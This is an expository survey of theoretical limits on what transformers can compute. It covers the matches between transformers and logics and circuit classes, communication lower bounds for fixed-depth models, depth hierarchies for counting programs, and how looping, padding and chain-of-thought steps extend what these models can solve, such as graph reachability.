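In a September 2026 paper, Ahvonen and colleagues study the original transformer design, in which an encoder without masking processes the input and a separate decoder generates the output while attending to the encoder's results. With floating-point numbers, softmax attention and no position encodings, such transformers recognise exactly the properties determined by how often each token occurs, counted up to some cap. For example, they can check that an input has exactly five a's, but not that it has more a's than b's.

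Without position encodings, unlimited precision reverses this. The transformer can then compare the number of a's with the number of b's, but it cannot recognise exactly five a's, because exact averages depend only on the proportions of the tokens. This limit still holds in Ahvonen and colleagues' setting, where the decoder can generate any number of tokens before it accepts. So higher precision doesn't simply add to what these models can do.

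They also recount other recent exact matches between transformers and logics. Jerad and others found that transformers with masked hard attention and fixed precision match the same past-only logic as Li and Cotterell's transformers if ties go to the leftmost position. The tie-breaking rule can therefore determine whether a transformer matches this small fragment or all of first-order logic with order. Andy Yang and others found that transformers that round everywhere except inside attention match the past-only logic with counting added. This logic is closely related to C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting over prefixes.

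### Proved and conditional limits

In the table, "no" means a proof rules out every transformer of that kind, and "yes" means some transformer of that kind answers the query on inputs of every length. "Masked" means each position attends only to earlier ones.

| Attention | Precision | Position encoding | Logic or class | Match | Parity | Majority | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
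| Unique hard, masked | any | none | FO with order | exact | no | no | no |
| Unique hard, masked | any | sine waves, rational frequencies | FO with order and remainders | exact | no | no | no |
| Unique hard, unmasked | any | any | AC0 | upper bound | no | no | no |
| Averaging hard | exact fractions | up to polynomially many bits | FO(M) | upper bound | yes | yes | open |
| Softmax | logarithmic to polynomial | easily computable | FO(M) | upper bound | yes | yes | open |
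| Softmax, unmasked | constant, exact averages | sine waves, rational frequencies | FOC[+;MOD] | upper bound | no | yes, if rounding down | no |
| Softmax, masked | constant, rounded sums | none | past-only temporal logic | exact | no | no | no |
| Softmax | constant, rounded sums | any | AC0 | upper bound | no | no | no |
| Softmax, encoder–decoder | constant, rounded sums | none | token counts up to a cap | exact | no | no | no |

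At constant precision, every version of the model provably fails on reachability, and some of the logics match the transformers exactly. At logarithmic precision, the bound is looser, because FO(M) may define queries that no transformer of fixed width can answer. The limits that follow from it are also mostly conditional, because those on reachability and the S5 word problem assume that TC0 differs from larger classes. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that these transformers cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, a limit that needs no such assumption.

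Constant precision matches real models in using a fixed number of bits, but theorems about it cover inputs of every length, including those far too long for the number format. Merrill and Sabharwal prefer logarithmic precision because practical formats can represent equal attention over any context in normal use. For a context of 256,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 18, so a 16-bit number has nearly that many bits. A real model at that length therefore fits either description, but reachability has been proved impossible only for constant precision.

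## Limits on fixed depth that rest on no conjecture

A transformer with logarithmic precision can only compute functions in TC0, but nobody has proved that reachability lies outside TC0, so this bound doesn't prove that the transformer can't solve reachability. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying the models directly instead of the circuits that simulate them. They measure how much information attention can move between parts of the input, or how deeply a model has to nest its counts. The limits they prove would still hold if TC0 turned out to equal P.

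### One layer as a narrow channel

Suppose a prompt names the mother of each of n people, then gives the professions of n women, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. This is function composition: the model has to apply one function, g, to John and another, f, to the result. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably when

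H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the width of each head's output and p is the number of bits per stored number.

Their proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye holds the list of professions, Grace holds the list of mothers, and Xavier holds the question. At the token "John", each head computes a weighted sum over all tokens and divides it by the sum of the weights. Both sums split by owner:

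output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

Xavier can therefore compute the layer's output if Faye sends F and F′ and Grace sends G and G′. F is d numbers and F′ is one number, so Faye sends H(d + 1)p bits across all H heads. Faye may know the question is about John, but not who John's mother is, because only Grace has that list.

There are nⁿ possible lists of professions, and telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message. These lists give at least one woman different professions. If she is John's mother, Xavier gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong for one of them.

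This limit applies at realistic sizes. With 64 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, Faye sends 132,096 bits, which is too few once n reaches about 10,000. At n = 20,000, the theorem implies an error rate of at least nearly 18% on random functions.

The layer fails because it must look up the profession at a token that does not contain the name. Composition itself is not the obstacle, since the proof lets Grace send any number of bits. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, isolate this difficulty in a simpler task, where the model receives n bits and a number i and must output the i-th bit. One small softmax layer is enough if i is the last token, but the model needs two layers if i comes first and it has to answer at a separate end token.

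A second layer also removes the obstacle in the John's mother example, so the Faye and Grace argument does not extend to deeper models. For deeper models, Peng and colleagues show that transformers cannot decide reachability if L differs from NL, which is a conjecture.

### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional limit for softmax models of any fixed depth. It covers decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Their task is a chain of lookups, here with three tables in this order:

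- the rainfall for each month and city
- the city of the head office for each year and company
- the employer of each person

After the tables, the prompt names a person, Ada, and ends with one token that contains both 1990 and March. The question is how much rain falls in March in the city where Ada's employer had its head office in 1990.

A four-layer decoder can answer this with one head per layer. The last token fetches Ada's name, then the employer, then the city, then the rainfall. In general, L tables take L + 1 layers, and the width needs to grow only as a fixed power of log n, where n is now the length of the prompt.

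The order of the tables prevents shortcuts. An entry in the head-office table that reads "Paris" could fetch rainfall for Paris in advance, because the rainfall table comes earlier. But the month comes later, so the entry would have to fetch the rainfall for every possible month. The task uses far more than twelve "months", so one vector can't hold all those values.

Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer decoder cannot solve the task with L tables whenever

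H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

provided L is at most roughly log log n.

The proof again gives each part of the prompt to a different player, and each layer becomes one round of messages. In each round, every player sends a question to all players with earlier parts of the prompt. Each of them replies with at most 2Hdp bits for each token the asking player holds. The players who replied then forget the question, because in a decoder later tokens cannot change the vectors of earlier ones.

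Chen and colleagues construct, round by round, a large set of rainfall tables for which the last token receives identical messages through all L rounds. The rest of the prompt can still vary, and it can select so many different rainfall entries that two tables in the set must differ on at least one of them. The decoder gives the same answer for both tables, so it is wrong for one of them.

For any fixed number of tables, some decoder of fixed depth succeeds. But if the number of tables can vary from prompt to prompt, the theorem rules out every decoder with fixed depth, fixed width and logarithmic precision. If such a decoder has L layers, its Hdp is proportional to log n. This is eventually smaller than n^(2^(−4L)), so the decoder fails on long enough prompts with L tables. Transformers with these limits therefore provably cannot answer this iterated query in general, at least with masking.

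The result does not carry over directly to reachability, because the proof relies on the year and the month appearing only at the end. An ordinary list of connections has no such delayed information, so a decoder may be able to combine steps in advance by pointer doubling. An encoder, which has no masking, can use pointer doubling even in the task with tables. One layer copies the year and the month to every position, and about 2 log₂ L further layers complete the chain.

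Proving a similar limit for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Chen and colleagues consider circuits in which each gate's output depends only on how many 1s it receives. An encoder with 6L layers can simulate any such circuit of depth L with s wires, if Hdp is about (s/n)² and the weights may differ between positions. So a proof that some task requires Hdp of at least n^ε with 18 layers would also prove that such circuits of depth three need at least about n^(1+ε/2) wires for that task. When they wrote, researchers had no useful bound for such circuits even with a linear number of wires.

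### The bound at real sizes

With four layers, the exponent 2^(−4L) is 1/65,536. For a prompt of a million tokens, the lower bound on Hdp is about 1.0002, so the theorem rules out only a model with one head, one dimension and one bit. A small four-layer model with 8 heads of width 64 and 16-bit numbers has an Hdp of 8,192. The theorem applies to it only for prompts of at least 8,192^65,536 tokens, or about 10^256,468.

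For a transformer with 80 layers, 64 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 131,072 and the exponent is 2^(−320), so the required length is about 10^(10^97) tokens. Kurtulush (2026) did the same calculation in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* for two versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight language model, and got about 10^(10^34) tokens for the 28-layer version and 10^(10^78) for the 64-layer version.

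These numbers are so large partly because the proof makes each table vastly larger than the next one in the prompt, and partly because the formula rounds up generously. For the small four-layer model, the tables used in the proof would take up about 10^57,000 tokens, which is far fewer than the formula gives but still too many for any real prompt. The theorem guarantees that the models fail at these lengths and beyond, but it does not show that they succeed on shorter prompts.

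The theorem also assumes finite precision, because its proof counts bits. Kozachinskiy and others removed this assumption for a single layer in 2025. In July 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues described the problem as still open for transformers with several layers and exact real numbers, even with masking.

Such a limit is known for recurrent networks, for Mamba (a newer recurrent design) and for masled linear attention, a variant of softmax attention that needs less compute. Given n bits followed by an index i, a constant number of small layers of any of these kinds cannot output the i-th bit. These models have to compress all n bits into a few numbers before i arrives. A single real number could store all the bits in its digits, but a short calculation with ordinary arithmetic and exponentials cannot extract an arbitrary one. Softmax attention avoids the problem because it can still access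 the original bits after i arrives.

### Nested counts

The communication bounds allow a model's weights to change with the length of the prompt. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove a limit for transformers whose weights are the same at every length. They use the programming language C-RASP, which moves information between positions only by prefix counting:

C(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i where B(j) is true.

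A program can add and compare such counts, and then count the positions where a comparison is true. For example, brackets match if the string has equally many opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. On the string)( the counts are:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
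| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Number of "yes" so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but the last row is not zero, so the brackets don't match. This program has depth two because its last row counts the results of other counts.

Without position encodings, masked softmax transformers that have k layers and round everywhere except inside attention recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs of depth k, meaning programs that nest counts at most k deep. Any limit on what these programs can recognise therefore also applies to the transformers.

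The languages that separate one depth from the next contain strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's. The strings in L₂ have a block of a's followed by a block of b's, the strings in L₃ have another block of a's after that, and so on. Yang and colleagues prove that recognizing L_(k+1) requires k + 1 layers.

For k = 1, a program of depth one cannot recognize L₂ because it can use only the last letter and the total counts. These are the same for aabb and abab, but only aabb is in L₂. Depth two is enough, because a program can then count the a's that have a b somewhere before them and check that there are none.

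For larger k, the proof represents each string as a path on a grid, with one step right for each a and one step up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", divides the grid along a straight line. A large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of these lines crosses. If the path before and after the rectangle is fixed, every innermost comparison has a constant value inside it, so one level of counting can be deleted. Each deletion uses up one block of the language.

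When only one level is left, the program cannot detect the order of the letters inside the remaining rectangle. One order gives a string with k + 1 blocks and another gives a string with k + 3, so the program must give the wrong answer for one of them.

Christoph Behle, Andreas Krebs and Stephanie Reifferscheid developed this technique in 2009 for two-variable majority logic. Formulas in this logic can compare the order of positions and use majority quantifiers, but they may use only two variable names, x and y. A formula can count positions y to the left or right of x, and inside that count it can reuse the name x to count positions relative to y. The logic is equivalent to an extension of C-RASP that also counts over suffixes. Counting in both directions reduces the depth needed to find an a, a later b and a still later c. Prefix counts need three levels, while a two-way program can start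 from the b and needs only two.

Yang and colleagues prove that the two-way logic can also express more with each added level, and derive a new depth hierarchy for a uniform class of linear-size threshold circuits. But FO(M) allows any number of variables and arithmetic on positions, so the result leaves open whether TC0 differs from larger classes.

This limit also depends on how restricted attention is. If a head can read the previous letter, two layers recognise L_k for every k, because the first marks each change of letter and the second counts the marks. Yang and colleagues therefore need other languages to prove a hierarchy for transformers with common position encodings, and they expect its effects to appear only on extremely long inputs.

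A more general objection is that C-RASP has no content-dependent lookup. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, point out that each prefix count corresponds to a head that attends equally to all earlier positions. A real head can instead attend to particular positions by matching one token's content with another's, as in finding the connection that starts at point 3. Altabaa et al. prove that C-RASP programs need exponential size for a retrieval task that softmax transformers solve efficiently.

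This is consistent with the exact match, because the match preserves depth but not size. At fixed precision, a head's query vector has only finitely many possible values, so a program can include a separate count for each, though the number of counts is exponential in the number of bits in the vector. If precision grows with the input, no fixed list of counts can cover every value. The hierarchy is therefore a firm result about fixed precision, but it is little help in understanding how a log-precision transformer might follow a path through a graph.

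### Graphs without numbered points

The logical argument applies most directly to graph neural networks, which process a graph without numbering its points. Each point starts with a vector that depends only on its label. In every layer, the network adds up the vectors of each point's neighbours and combines the sum with the point's own vector, using the same weights everywhere.

In 2020, Pablo Barceló and others compared graph neural networks with graded modal logic, which describes a graph as seen from one of its points. The logic's only quantifier is "at least m neighbours satisfy φ". Among the queries that first-order logic can define, networks with a fixed number of layers answer exactly those that graded modal logic can express. The networks can also answer some queries outside first-order logic, such as whether a point has more red neighbours than blue ones.

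Write ◇φ for "some connection leads to a point where φ is true". Then t is at most three steps away if

t ∨ ◇(t ∨ ◇(t ∨ ◇t)).

In the six-point example, this is false at point 0, because the path to point 5 has four steps. Each further step requires another nested ◇ and another layer. The midpoint formulas double the distance with each quantifier, but modal logic cannot do this because ◇ only moves to a neighbour.

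A recurrent graph network applies the same layer repeatedly until its answers stop changing. In 2024, Maximilian Pflueger, David Tena Cucala and Egor Kostylev found a similar correspondence between recurrent networks and graded modal logic with fixed points, although the exact match depends on the rule for stopping. This logic can express reachability as the least X such that X = t ∨ ◇X. It can also express alternating reachability, because the rule for that problem refers only to "some exit" and "every exit". The gap between first-order and fixed-point logic thus corresponds to a proved gap between fixed-layer and recurrent networks.

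Neither higher precision nor a global sum over all points lets these networks decide whether s and t are connected. They fail on the same cycles as first-order logic, and for the same reason. In one graph, s and t are on opposite sides of a single cycle, and in the other they are in two separate cycles. For four layers, one cycle of 20 points and two of 10 points are enough, and for 80 layers, one cycle of 324 points and two of 162 points. These graphs would easily fit into an ordinary prompt, unlike the inputs in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

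If s and t are unmarked, all points on these cycles have identical vectors after every round, so even a recurrent network cannot distinguish one cycle from two, however many rounds it runs.

This argument does not apply to a transformer that reads a graph as a list of connections between numbered points. Any token can use a point's number to look up a connection anywhere in the list, so distance in the graph does not limit which tokens can exchange information in a single layer.

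### The bound from parallel computation

In 2024, Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky used a similar pair of cycles to derive a conditional limit for transformers that read numbered points. They compare a transformer with a model called massively parallel computation, in which a cluster of machines shares an input too large for any one of them to store. In each round, every machine can do any amount of computation on its own data, and then exchanges a limited amount of data with the others.

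As Altabaa and colleagues explain, a transformer can carry out R rounds of a computer cluster's computation in a number of layers proportional to R, and the cluster can simulate L transformer layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. The limit then follows from the conjecture that distinguishing one cycle of n points from two cycles of n/2 points each takes about log n rounds if each machine's memory is much smaller than the input.

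Under this conjecture, a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log n to decide connectivity, unless its width is close to the length of the input. The same method applies to k-hop induction, where in each hop the model finds the latest earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it. Pointer doubling lets a transformer complete k hops with a number of layers proportional to log k, and the conjecture implies that it cannot do better.

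| Method | Models it covers | Task that defeats k layers | Needs a conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | decoders whose Hdp is below a tiny power of n | a chain of k table lookups | no |
| Nested counts | masked softmax, fixed precision outside attention | recognising k + 1 blocks of letters | no |
| Graph neural networks | unnumbered points, any precision | reaching a point k + 1 steps away | no |
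| Massively parallel computation | encoders and decoders much narrower than the input is long | a number of hops exponential in k | yes |

The conjecture would be very hard to prove because it implies that NC1 differs from L. A constant number of rounds is enough to solve every problem in NC1, so the conjecture puts connectivity outside NC1, while Reingold's algorithm puts undirected connectivity in L. The conjecture is a stronger assumption than TC0 ≠ L, which is already enough to put connectivity beyond fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision, but it also gives an estimate of how fast the number of layers has to grow.

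## What happens when depth, loops or written steps grow with the input

If transformers can't decide reachability because their number of layers is fixed, letting that number grow with the input should remove the obstacle. We can also predict from the logics how fast it has to grow. Repeated squaring decides reachability in about log n rounds, so about log n layers should be enough. For alternating reachability, no known method takes so few rounds, so a little extra depth should not help.

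Researchers usually study growing depth in looped transformers, which repeat the same block of layers more times for longer inputs. The weights stay the same, so one finite model covers inputs of every length, much as one repeated block of quantifiers covers structures of every size.

### Doubling along a chain

Consider the chain 0→3→6→1→4→7→2→5. The input has one token for each of the eight points, in numerical order, and each token stores its own number and a pointer to the next point. Point 5, the end of the chain, points to itself. In every layer, each token attends to the token whose number matches its pointer, and replaces its pointer with the one it finds there. With the points in chain order, the pointers change as follows:

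| Point | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After layer 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first layer, token 0 looks up point 3 and copies its pointer to 6, which is two steps from 0. In the second layer, it looks up point 6, whose pointer now also leads two steps ahead, to 4. In the third, it looks up point 4, whose pointer now leads to the end of the chain. Three layers cover all seven steps, and twenty would cover more than a million. Every layer does the same thing, so one looped layer is enough. Each token stores two numbers of about log n bits, so the vectors don't need to widen as the chain gets longer.

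This example needs attention without masking because some pointers lead to later tokens. In k-hop induction, every hop leads to an earlier token, so masked attention works too. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, construct a masked transformer that completes k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so 16 hops take six layers. The transformer has one head per layer and a width that doesn't depend on k.

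Regular languages also need only about log n layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a looped transformer can recognise any regular language in 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers. The transformer uses the same tree of pairings that puts regular languages in NC1. In each round, the remaining tokens merge their tables of state changes in pairs. A given automaton has only finitely many possible tables, so the network at each position can store the result of every possible merger. The looped transformer uses part of each round to work out which tokens are still active, and if the weights may differ between rounds, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. The product of 1,000 rearrangements in S5 then takes 45 layers instead of 89.

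### Graphs with several exits

One pointer per point is not enough if a point can lead directly to several others. After a few rounds of doubling, a point may reach almost all the others, and recording which ones takes up to n bits. A fixed-width vector with logarithmic precision holds only about log n bits. The transformer therefore needs storage space for every pair of points.

Merrill and Sabharwal provide this room in the input. The graph takes up n² tokens, one for each ordered pair of points, and n³ blank tokens follow, one for each triple. The token for the pair (i,j) stores B(i,j), which is true if the transformer has already found a path from i to j. Each round takes two layers:

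1. The token for the triple (i,k,j) looks up B(i,k) and B(k,j), and stores whether both are true.
2. The token for the pair (i,j) averages over the n triples (i,k,j) with different midpoints k, and sets B(i,j) to true if the average is above zero.

The construction uses triples because attention compares only two tokens at a time, while checking a midpoint involves three pairs. In the six-point example, the first round establishes that 0 reaches 4 through 3 and that 4 reaches 5 through 2. In the second round, the token for (0,4,5) retrieves both results, so B(0,5) becomes true.

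This is squaring carried out by attention layers, and each pass through the loop corresponds to one copy of Immerman's quantifier block. Including the layers that set up the tokens and read the answer, the transformer has 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers. For a graph of a thousand points, that is 38 layers, but the input then includes a billion blank tokens.

Undirected graphs need much less space than directed ones. Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer can find all connected components in a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between connected points. It needs no blank tokens, and its width can grow as any fixed positive power of n, however small. The points of an undirected graph divide into separate groups whose members can all reach one another, so one label per point records the answer. This fails for directed graphs, where a may reach b even though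 b cannot reach a, and no known method that takes about log n rounds uses only one label per point.

### Padding adds room and looping adds rounds

Besides storing triples of points, the blank tokens, or padding, can be used to evaluate any FO(M) formula, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. For a formula with k variables, the transformer gets n^k blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each further layer evaluates one more level of the formula for all assignments in parallel.

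For ∃z φ, each token attends equally to the n tokens that match it on every variable except z. If φ is true at c of them, the average is c/n, and the token tests whether this exceeds 1/(2n). For ∀z, the threshold is (2n − 1)/(2n). A majority quantifier over pairs of positions works the same way, with n² tokens and a threshold of one half. For example, when x = 0 and y = 4 in the six-point graph, the only midpoint that makes the two-step formula ∃z (E(x,z) ∧ E(z,y)) true is 3, so the average is 1/6, above the threshold of 1/12.

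The number of layers depends only on the formula, so transformers with fixed depth, averaging hard attention and polynomially many blank padding tokens can compute everything in uniform TC0. They can compute nothing outside it, because the translation into FO(M) also covers padded transformers. If TC0 equals NL, some padded transformer of fixed depth decides directed reachability, so proving that none can is exactly as hard as proving that the two classes differ.

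Padding also compensates for masking. A masked transformer can imitate an unmasked one of ℓ layers if the input is followed by ℓn blank tokens, divided into ℓ blocks of n. Each block carries out one layer by reading the block before it, which the mask allows because all of that block's tokens come earlier.

Loops extend the exact match to larger classes. TC^d is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates solve in depth proportional to (log n)^d. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, for every d ≥ 1, padded transformers that loop about (log n)^d times solve exactly the problems in TC^d whose circuits can be generated by a machine with logarithmic memory. Repeating a block of first-order and majority quantifiers (log n)^d times also gives circuits of this depth, so loops correspond to the rounds in Immerman's hierarchy.

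The proof builds up from reachability:

- A padded transformer of fixed depth can carry out any first-order translation between problems.
- Directed reachability is complete for NL under such translations, and about log n loops decide it, so about log n loops are enough for every problem in NL.
- This includes any translation that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute, and one such translation turns every problem in TC^d into evaluating a given circuit of depth (log n)^d.
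- A looped transformer can evaluate that circuit one level at a time.

If the number of loops can grow as any fixed power of log n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in NC. They still can't solve alternating reachability or Horn satisfiability unless NC equals P, which is consistent with the number of rounds these problems seem to need.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these matches hold across several attention types, widths and uniformity conditions, as long as the model has enough memory per token to distinguish positions. At constant precision, where padding gives only AC0, looping adds depth in the same way. Without padding, small changes to the model can change what it computes, and the results rarely match a standard circuit class.

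### Depth against width in training

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether it does on A5, the group of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Like S5, A5 is not solvable, and its word problem is complete for NC1. They trained ordinary transformers without loops to output the running product at every position, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements. For each model size, they recorded the last position n at which the best run had at least 95% accuracy.

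With the width fixed at 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results followed

layers ≈ 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, slightly more than the four that their construction needs when each round has different weights. By this formula, six layers can handle about 23 elements, and 24 layers can handle about 310.

With the depth fixed at six layers and the width between 128 and 1,024, the results followed

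n ≈ 7.2 log₂ (width) − 41.7.

Doubling the width added only about seven elements. Reaching 310 elements with six layers would take a width of about 2⁴⁹, if the formula held that far. A theorem in the same paper supports this result: a transformer with fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of n, provided a machine with logarithmic memory can generate its weights. The experiment shows that depth helped far more than width on this task. It can't establish that width has to grow exponentially, because it included only four widths and a power law would fit points on this line almost as well.

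### Written steps as iteration

Chain of thought also restores iteration, because each written token leads to another forward pass, so t tokens give t rounds in sequence. However, a loop carries forward the updated vectors at every position, while a written step adds only one token to the input of later passes. This makes a large difference when there are few steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) first showed that a transformer that writes a logarithmic number of steps stays within L. Their later paper on log depth tightens this to TC0, building on work by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma. The tighter bound holds because the number of possible chains this short is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel. With log₂ n steps, there are exactly n possible chains if the vocabulary has two tokens, and about n^15.6 if it has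 50,000. For each candidate chain, the circuit computes what the model would write after every prefix and compares this with the candidate's next token. Only the chain that the model would write passes every check, and the circuit reads the answer from it.

A transformer with padding can solve directed reachability in about log n loops, but log n written steps are not enough unless TC0 equals NL.

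A transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a linear number of written steps, since it can write down the state after each symbol. For the S5 word problem, it writes the running product. A fixed-depth transformer without chain of thought cannot solve this problem unless TC0 equals NC1. Kolaitis and Sengupta recount the more general result that a transformer with averaging hard attention can use a linear number of steps to compute every function that a machine computes in linear time.

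For longer computations, the transformer in the 2023 paper simulates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on tapes, moving one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbols the machine writes and the directions it moves. To compute the next step, the transformer needs the symbol in the current cell, so it looks up what the machine last wrote there.

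The transformer can calculate the machine's position on a tape by averaging all earlier moves, counting each move right as +1 and each move left as −1. But the average depends on the number of steps so far, so position 3 appears as 0.3 after ten steps and as 0.06 after fifty. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each average with one divided by the number of steps, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.02). Both pairs point in the same direction as (3, 1), so rescaling them to a standard length makes them equal. An attention head can then match the two visits to the same cell.

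With t written steps, a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, assuming averaging hard attention and small changes to the usual masking and rescaling. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer on an input of length n in time about n² + t², apart from logarithmic factors. Transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, the class that FO(LFP) defines on ordered structures.

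A chain of thought can carry out a fixed-point rule, such as the one for alternating reachability, in rounds. In each round, the model can write out the list of connections and mark those that lead to a point already in W, the set of points from which Reacher wins. It then uses the marks to find the points that the rule adds to W, and writes them down. A graph of n points needs at most n rounds, so the chain has polynomial length. The limit on padded and looped transformers doesn't apply to the chain because it uses far more sequential steps.

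| What grows with the input | Problems solved | Directed reachability | Alternating reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding only, polynomial | exactly uniform TC0 | no, unless TC0 = NL | no, unless TC0 = P |
| Padding and about log n loops | exactly TC¹ | yes | no, unless TC¹ = P |
| Padding and polylogarithmically many loops | exactly NC | yes | no, unless NC = P |
| Written steps, about log n | at most TC0 | no, unless TC0 = NL | no, unless TC0 = P |
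| Written steps, polynomially many | exactly P | yes | yes |

Loops are at least as powerful as chains of thought for deterministic computations. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) restates the result that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain in as many iterations as the chain has steps. Chain of thought has the advantage that a model can choose its written tokens at random. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) concludes that chain of thought is therefore better suited to probabilistic inference, while looping is better suited to deterministic problems where much of the work can be done in parallel.

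### How many written steps a problem needs

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of written steps strictly increases what transformers can compute. But such a hierarchy doesn't specify how many steps a particular problem needs.

Sanford and colleagues prove unconditionally that a single-layer transformer needs at least k written steps for k-hop induction, unless the product of its width, number of heads and precision is at least about N/k⁶ for an input of N tokens. One step per hop is also enough. Doubling the number of hops covered at each layer takes only about log k layers, so for this task a few extra layers can replace a long chain of written steps.

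Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove lower bounds on the length of the chain of thought for transformers with unique hard attention and any fixed number of layers. They show that a chain for the parity of N bits must have a length proportional to N. This doesn't follow simply from the fact that each head reads just one position, because the whole input can influence which position that is. For instance, a single head can compute the AND of N bits by attending to a 0 if there is one.

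Their proof uses random restrictions, like the proof that parity is outside AC0. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits can make every vector in the transformer depend on at most a constant number of the bits that remain free. If each written token then depends on at most 100 free bits, a chain of N/1,000 tokens depends on at most N/10 of them. Fixing those bits as well fixes the chain and the answer, although most of the input is still free. Flipping one of the remaining free bits changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer is wrong for some input.

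The same method gives bounds for other problems:

| Problem | Steps needed, up to a constant factor | Best chain known |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Reachability without cycles, with V points and E connections | E log V | E log V |

A regular language needs a chain of thought of linear length unless it is in AC0, in which case it needs none. Computing parity with blank tokens instead of written steps takes a superpolynomial number of them. All these bounds hold without unproven conjectures, but they depend on hard attention. Parity, multiplication and the median are in TC0, so a padded transformer with averaging attention can compute them without writing any steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of transformer can learn chains of sublinear length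 for these problems.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much information each step can use. Wherever the text is split in two, the next token can depend on the first part only through a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of its tokens. The paper proves that, under this limit, the number of written tokens must grow linearly with the input for majority, reachability, and finding two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number. Following a chain of pointers needs at most one written token per hop, and the chain can have far fewer hops than the input has tokens.

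Parity needs a long chain of thought in the hard-attention model but none under Tomlinson and colleagues' limit on information, because a single bit can record whether the first part of the input has an odd number of ones. Their bound for majority does not carry over to real transformers, since one averaging head can compute majority. As Altabaa and colleagues point out, no theorem connects this limit to transformers. Both models give linear bounds for reachability, but neither bound proves that a softmax transformer needs that many steps.

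Tomlinson and colleagues also measured how much OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes on their three problems, with sizes from 5 to 101. The length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to input size, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. The model wrote more than it needed to, since it still solved nearly all the largest reachability problems when they turned off its internal reasoning and asked for a visible chain of exactly 200 words. Limits of 50 or 100 words lowered its accuracy.

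Training can require longer chains than the theory does. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on the A5 word problem with chains that contained only every k-th running product. Only models that wrote every product succeeded, and all the others guessed at random. Multiplying two elements of A5 only requires a table of 3,600 entries, so suitable weights exist for k = 2, and the failure there must come from training. Amiri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on parity with up to 500 bits, and their models succeeded as long as the chain included about every third step.

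## What the limits say at a finite context length

The theorems about fixed depth concern inputs of unlimited length, but every real model has a maximum input length. This leaves them open to the objection that, up to any fixed length, first-order logic can define every query, even alternating reachability, because a formula can list all the cases.

Six points have 36 possible connections, which makes 2^36, or about 69 billion, different graphs. A formula can describe each graph completely by stating which of the 36 connections exist. Using "or" to join the descriptions of all the graphs where the answer is yes gives a formula for the query. As a circuit, this formula has one AND gate per description and a single OR gate, so its depth is two. The same method works for any larger fixed number of points. So the result that no first-order formula defines reachability on all graphs does not rule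 out anything for one model with one context window.

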